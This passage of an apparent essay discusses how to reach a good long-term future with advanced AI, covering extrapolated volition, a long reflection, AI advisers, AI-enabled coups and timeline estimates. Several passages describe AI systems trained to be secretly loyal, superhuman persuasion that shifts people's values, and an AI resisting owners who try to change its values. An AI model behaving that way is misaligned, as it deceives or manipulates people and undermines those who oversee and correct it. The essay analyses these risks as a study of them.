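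The figure for Flourishing is very uncertain. MacAskill once put it below 1%, then moved towards 10%, and now says 5% to 10%. He and Fin Moorhouse explain this in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The figure also depends on what people can imagine. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of the futures a person considers possible. Someone who can imagine more spectacular futures will therefore put Flourishing lower, even if they expect the same things to happen.

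Preventing a catastrophe may also be worth less than the multiplication implies, because a world that nearly destroys itself is probably badly run in other ways. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. A project that learned it had just prevented a catastrophe could be 95% sure that its world was badly run. It should then expect Flourishing of 1.9%, down from 10% before it learned this, so most of the work of improving the future would remain.

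Few people would push the project to work out what a good future is. The US government values a life at $10 million, and from that figure Forethought calculates that Americans would in principle pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of everyone in the country dying. There is no comparable demand for, for example, using the resources outside the solar system well. Some people might even oppose the work, since they could gain from denying rights to AI systems that deserved them.

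Moral progress may not continue by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that much past progress came from mistreated groups protesting and organising. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. An obedient AI would follow its owner's instructions just as efficiently when they were morally mistaken.

### Asking the AI what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is an early proposal for avoiding such mistakes. Under this proposal, a friendly AI would aim to do what people would want if they understood more, rather than what they tell it to do. For example, someone who asks for salt to sweeten their coffee wants sugar, and a helpful friend would pass them the sugar.

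Extending this to all of humanity is much harder. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes a procedure in which the AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were closer to who they wished to be. It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for desires that people converged on.

In 2014 Bostrom discussed the proposal as a form of indirect normativity, in which people give the AI a method for finding good values instead of a list of them. He tentatively favoured Yudkowsky's version. A list is risky because an AI might satisfy its wording in a way nobody intended, for example by drugging people to make them happy. Some researchers also think values are fragile, so a slightly wrong list would be almost worthless. *Superintelligence 14*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, compares this to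 getting one digit wrong in a phone number, but notes that people disagree about how fragile values are.

A project that tried this would have to build an AI that could predict how people would think after changes no one has gone through, so nobody could check its predictions against a real case. The project would also have to choose whose wishes to count and how to combine them, then let the AI act on the result even if the project's staff disliked it. This is far more ambitious than a pivotal act, which Yudkowsky wanted to require as little AI capability as possible.

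People's wishes also might not converge with more reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start in the same place and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. People may agree today mainly because they have reflected so little, and because the things they agree on, such as health and wealth, are useful for almost any purpose.

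If there are objective moral facts, careful thinkers might all discover them. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect those facts to seem strange to most people, who might then refuse to act on them. If there are no such facts, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two people who decided that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of mind to create. If they had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, they would have only about a 12% chance of agreeing on all of them.

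This is a bigger problem for someone who treats extrapolation as the definition of what is right. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* separates that theory from the proposal for AI. A defender of the proposal can answer that the AI needs to act only where people's wishes converge. Nearly everyone would want it to prevent extinction and cure diseases. But if MacAskill is right about Flourishing, these shared wishes would leave undecided whether the future achieves most of its possible value.

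### Giving people time to decide

The philosopher Toby Ord and MacAskill have argued for a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needed to think about its aims, and only then make choices it could not undo. MacAskill has since described a similar condition called viatopia, in which the risk of extinction is very low, many moral views can thrive, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. He thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to any particular vision of the ideal future.

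A leading project would then have to keep options open, including options its staff disliked. It might need to postpone deciding who gets the resources of space. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that the sun's total output over minutes or hours could power small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to the other galaxies within reach. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever arrives first could keep them indefinitely, so a few people could settle who owns nearly everything before reflection on what a good future is had really begun.

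A lead of three or four months is much too short for a reflection that might take decades or centuries. The leader would have to either persuade others to join an agreement or stop them from catching up for the whole period. In the second case it would be a singleton, and everyone else would rely on it to give up power at the end.

AI tools for reasoning and coordination are a more modest option. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that such tools could help people identify policies that serve their interests and cooperate to carry them out. Some moral disputes stem from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and an AI that predicted those consequences more accurately might settle the argument.

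AI tools could also help people who still disagreed to make bargains. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. A similar bargain could give the Milky Way to people with ordinary views of a good life, and the other galaxies to a smaller group that wanted to create as much happiness as possible. Each group might get almost everything it wanted.

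Such bargains need enforcement. Forethought suggests that two countries could train their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty, then inspect each other's systems to confirm that they will. This would require much better methods for understanding what happens inside an AI.

A careful project could begin building these tools during a short lead, without first deciding what a good future is. It would have to give useful versions to governments, rivals and the public, not just its own managers. It might also have to use computing power for tools that earned less than its other products.

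The tools would help only people who wanted to use them well. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview, and ask them how to achieve its goals rather than whether it is wrong. People might choose AI advisers in the same way. An AI adviser that had thought for the equivalent of millions of years might also be unable to explain its conclusions to people. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

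Great wealth would not necessarily make people more generous either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this weak evidence that even far richer people would not spend most of their money on others.

### Technology may outrun wisdom

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, raised a different problem in reply to Karnofsky's 2023 playbook. An aligned AI might speed up technology much more than philosophy, so humanity's power to make serious mistakes would grow faster than its wisdom to avoid them. He thinks alignment could have the same problem, if AI were better at making its successors more capable than at making them safe.

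Suppose AI made technological progress 20 times as fast and moral and political thinking three times as fast. In one year, people would face 20 years' worth of inventions with only three years' worth of thinking about how to use them. Kokotajlo similarly expects society to change more slowly than technology, because people will still think at their normal speed even with very fast AI assistants.

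The experiments on automated research give some reason to expect such a gap. AI agents did well when a program scored each attempt and badly when they had to judge their own ideas. Nobody has such a program for moral philosophy. But the experiments did not test philosophy, and no one has measured how much AI helps with it.

Dai therefore wants researchers to work on making AI better at philosophy. One commenter replied that wars and crime come mostly from people competing for limited resources, so the answer is to find bargains or create more wealth. Dai pointed out that Russia and Ukraine both have plenty of natural resources and birth rates too low to replace their populations. Europe's trade with Russia did not prevent the war in Ukraine, and the risk of war over Taiwan has grown even though China, Taiwan and the United States trade heavily. He considers the nationalism behind such conflicts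 partly a philosophical error. The commenter conceded that prosperity does not guarantee peace.

These examples support Dai's claim that bad values can override good economic incentives, but they don't show that better philosophy would have changed anyone's mind. Karnofsky agreed that the problem was a major concern and thought adapted versions of the measures in his playbook might help.

AI that is good at changing minds could make the problem worse. Conversations with AI can already shift people's political opinions. Forethought warns that superhuman persuasion, tailored to each individual, might lead people to adopt values they would not endorse. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some ideas might be so catchy that most people who considered them would adopt them and then find them hard to give up. Both warnings are speculative, but they are reasons to be careful about taking moral advice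 from AI.

If an AI could persuade people of almost anything, its success in persuading them would be weak evidence that it was right. Suppose it convinced people of a true moral claim 90% of the time and a false one 80% of the time. Someone who started out undecided and was then convinced should be only about 53% sure that the claim was true. Before relying on an AI's moral advice, a careful project could test whether the AI was equally persuasive when arguing for the opposite conclusion. The project would also be wise to let people consult AI advisers trained by other developers.

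### Who holds the lead

The people who control the leading AI may not want advice. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can stop it by refusing. A leader who could replace them with AI systems would not need their consent. The head of an AI project might also train its systems to be secretly loyal to him, or keep their most powerful abilities for himself.

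Alignment does not prevent a coup, because an AI that always obeys its owner would obey an order to help with one. MacAskill suggests giving AI good values of its own as well as making it accept correction. Such an AI might refuse to help a dictator, but it might also resist legitimate owners who wanted to change its values. The developers would have to decide which orders it should refuse, and other people would want to know what they had chosen.

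A regime that seized power could also last far longer than past dictatorships. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could make extreme kinds of lock-in technically possible. In Forethought's account of how this might work, a dominant government would train an AI to enforce a particular constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies in many places. The government could then reload the first version to check whether newer systems had drifted from their original purpose.

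Dictators eventually die, and their successors often want something different. But a dictator who could copy his mind into a computer might rule indefinitely and put copies of himself in every important office. If he could also design new citizens who approved of him, he might not need to spy on them.

Lasting control can start with temporary power. In Forethought's example, a world government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 to secure another 40. A careful project could make this harder by setting an end date for any emergency powers, as long as someone outside the project could enforce it.

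MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt some readers' suggestion that even a dictator might consult superintelligent advisers, discover what is good and do it. They argue that people who seize power are unusually likely to be cruel or selfish, and that a dictator can avoid hearing serious objections. Concentrated power also prevents bargains between people with different values. If 1% of people had good enough values, a random group of 20 rulers would have only an 18% chance of including at least one of them, while a group of 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one. Real rulers are not a random sample, but the example shows why spreading power could help even if most people never agreed about morality.

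This is an argument for having several leading AI projects. The case for a single project is that it would have no close rival forcing it to hurry and could keep dangerous systems in fewer places. Which is better depends partly on how well several projects could stop one another from seizing power. Suppose each project's managers have a 20% chance of attempting to seize power, and a single project's attempt would succeed 80% of the time. The total risk with a single project would then be 16%. With three projects, if each attempt had a 20% chance of succeeding against the other two, the total risk would be about 12%. If each had a 30% chance, the total would be about 17%, slightly higher than with a single project.

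One project could have several owners, and governments that distrust each other could share the power to approve its important decisions. They might agree too slowly to respond to an emergency, but no single group could easily use the AI against the others.

Kokotajlo prefers several AI projects to a single one, which is one reason his plan for an international slowdown would let others catch up. Developers would have to publish the values they train into their AI, so that nobody could hide a bias or a secret loyalty. He also wishes the companies would automate other jobs before their own research, so that people would understand AI better before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

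The opposing argument is that a lead gives its holder time to reflect. If rivals are close behind, a project may hand control to an AI with hastily chosen values because it fears that someone worse will do so first. A project with no close rival can wait, but only while its lead lasts, and only its own staff and advisers might take part in the reflection. Kokotajlo's plan would give many more people many more years to reflect, if governments agreed to it and kept their word.

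A leader could offer to let others catch up if everyone accepted limits. It would give up its lead in exchange for more time to reflect than it could have had alone. The United States made a similar offer when only it had atomic weapons, and the offer failed, so the leader would need to propose terms that did not require its rivals to take the first big risk.

### Whether a later arrival is worth more

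Forethought estimates that the future would be worth 30% to 50% more if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2035 (medium timelines) than if it did so by the end of 2027 (short timelines), assuming no AI takeover in either case. Mia Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities, each assuming the earlier conditions held, and multiplied them.

| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
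|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

The last row gives an advantage of 29% for Taylor and 54% for MacAskill. Taylor values the future four or five times as highly as MacAskill does, but they roughly agree about the benefit of a later date.

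Taylor's estimates in the top row combine the risks from the United States and China. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and a 22% risk that a few people then seize power if it does. She gives China a 10% chance, with a 50% risk. The combined risk is about 24%. For 2035, the American chance falls to 55% and the risk of a seizure to 10%, because she expects slower progress and better preparation. But China's chance rises to 30%, which offsets much of that reduction.

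Forethought says the main disadvantage of an early date is the risk of extreme concentration of power. In the table, however, the third and fourth rows improve more than the first, partly because rule by 100 people would count in the third row, although it is also a concentration of power. The result therefore depends heavily on guesses about whose values are good and how well people would reflect, which are much harder to judge than the chance of a coup.

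An even later date looks worse. Forethought puts the value for 2035 at 55% to 90% above the value for 2045, mainly because it expects authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045. Forethought gives Taylor's value for 2045 as 0.14, but her published percentages multiply to about 0.16, which would reduce her estimate of 2035's advantage from 93% to about 75%. Someone who trusted the United States less, or China more, could reach a different answer. Taylor and MacAskill say they might have favoured the early date if they had made the estimates on another day.

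The estimate also compares worlds in which AI naturally takes different amounts of time to develop. Forethought expects slower progress on longer timelines partly because AI would have turned out to be harder to build, which would not be true of a deliberate delay. Developers could keep accumulating chips during the delay, so progress might be even faster when they resumed. The eight years from 2027 to 2035 are also 24 times as long as a four-month lead, so if the benefit grew evenly over those years, a leader that used its whole lead to delay would make the future only about 1% to 2% more valuable. The months could matter much more if they came just as someone was choosing the AI's values.
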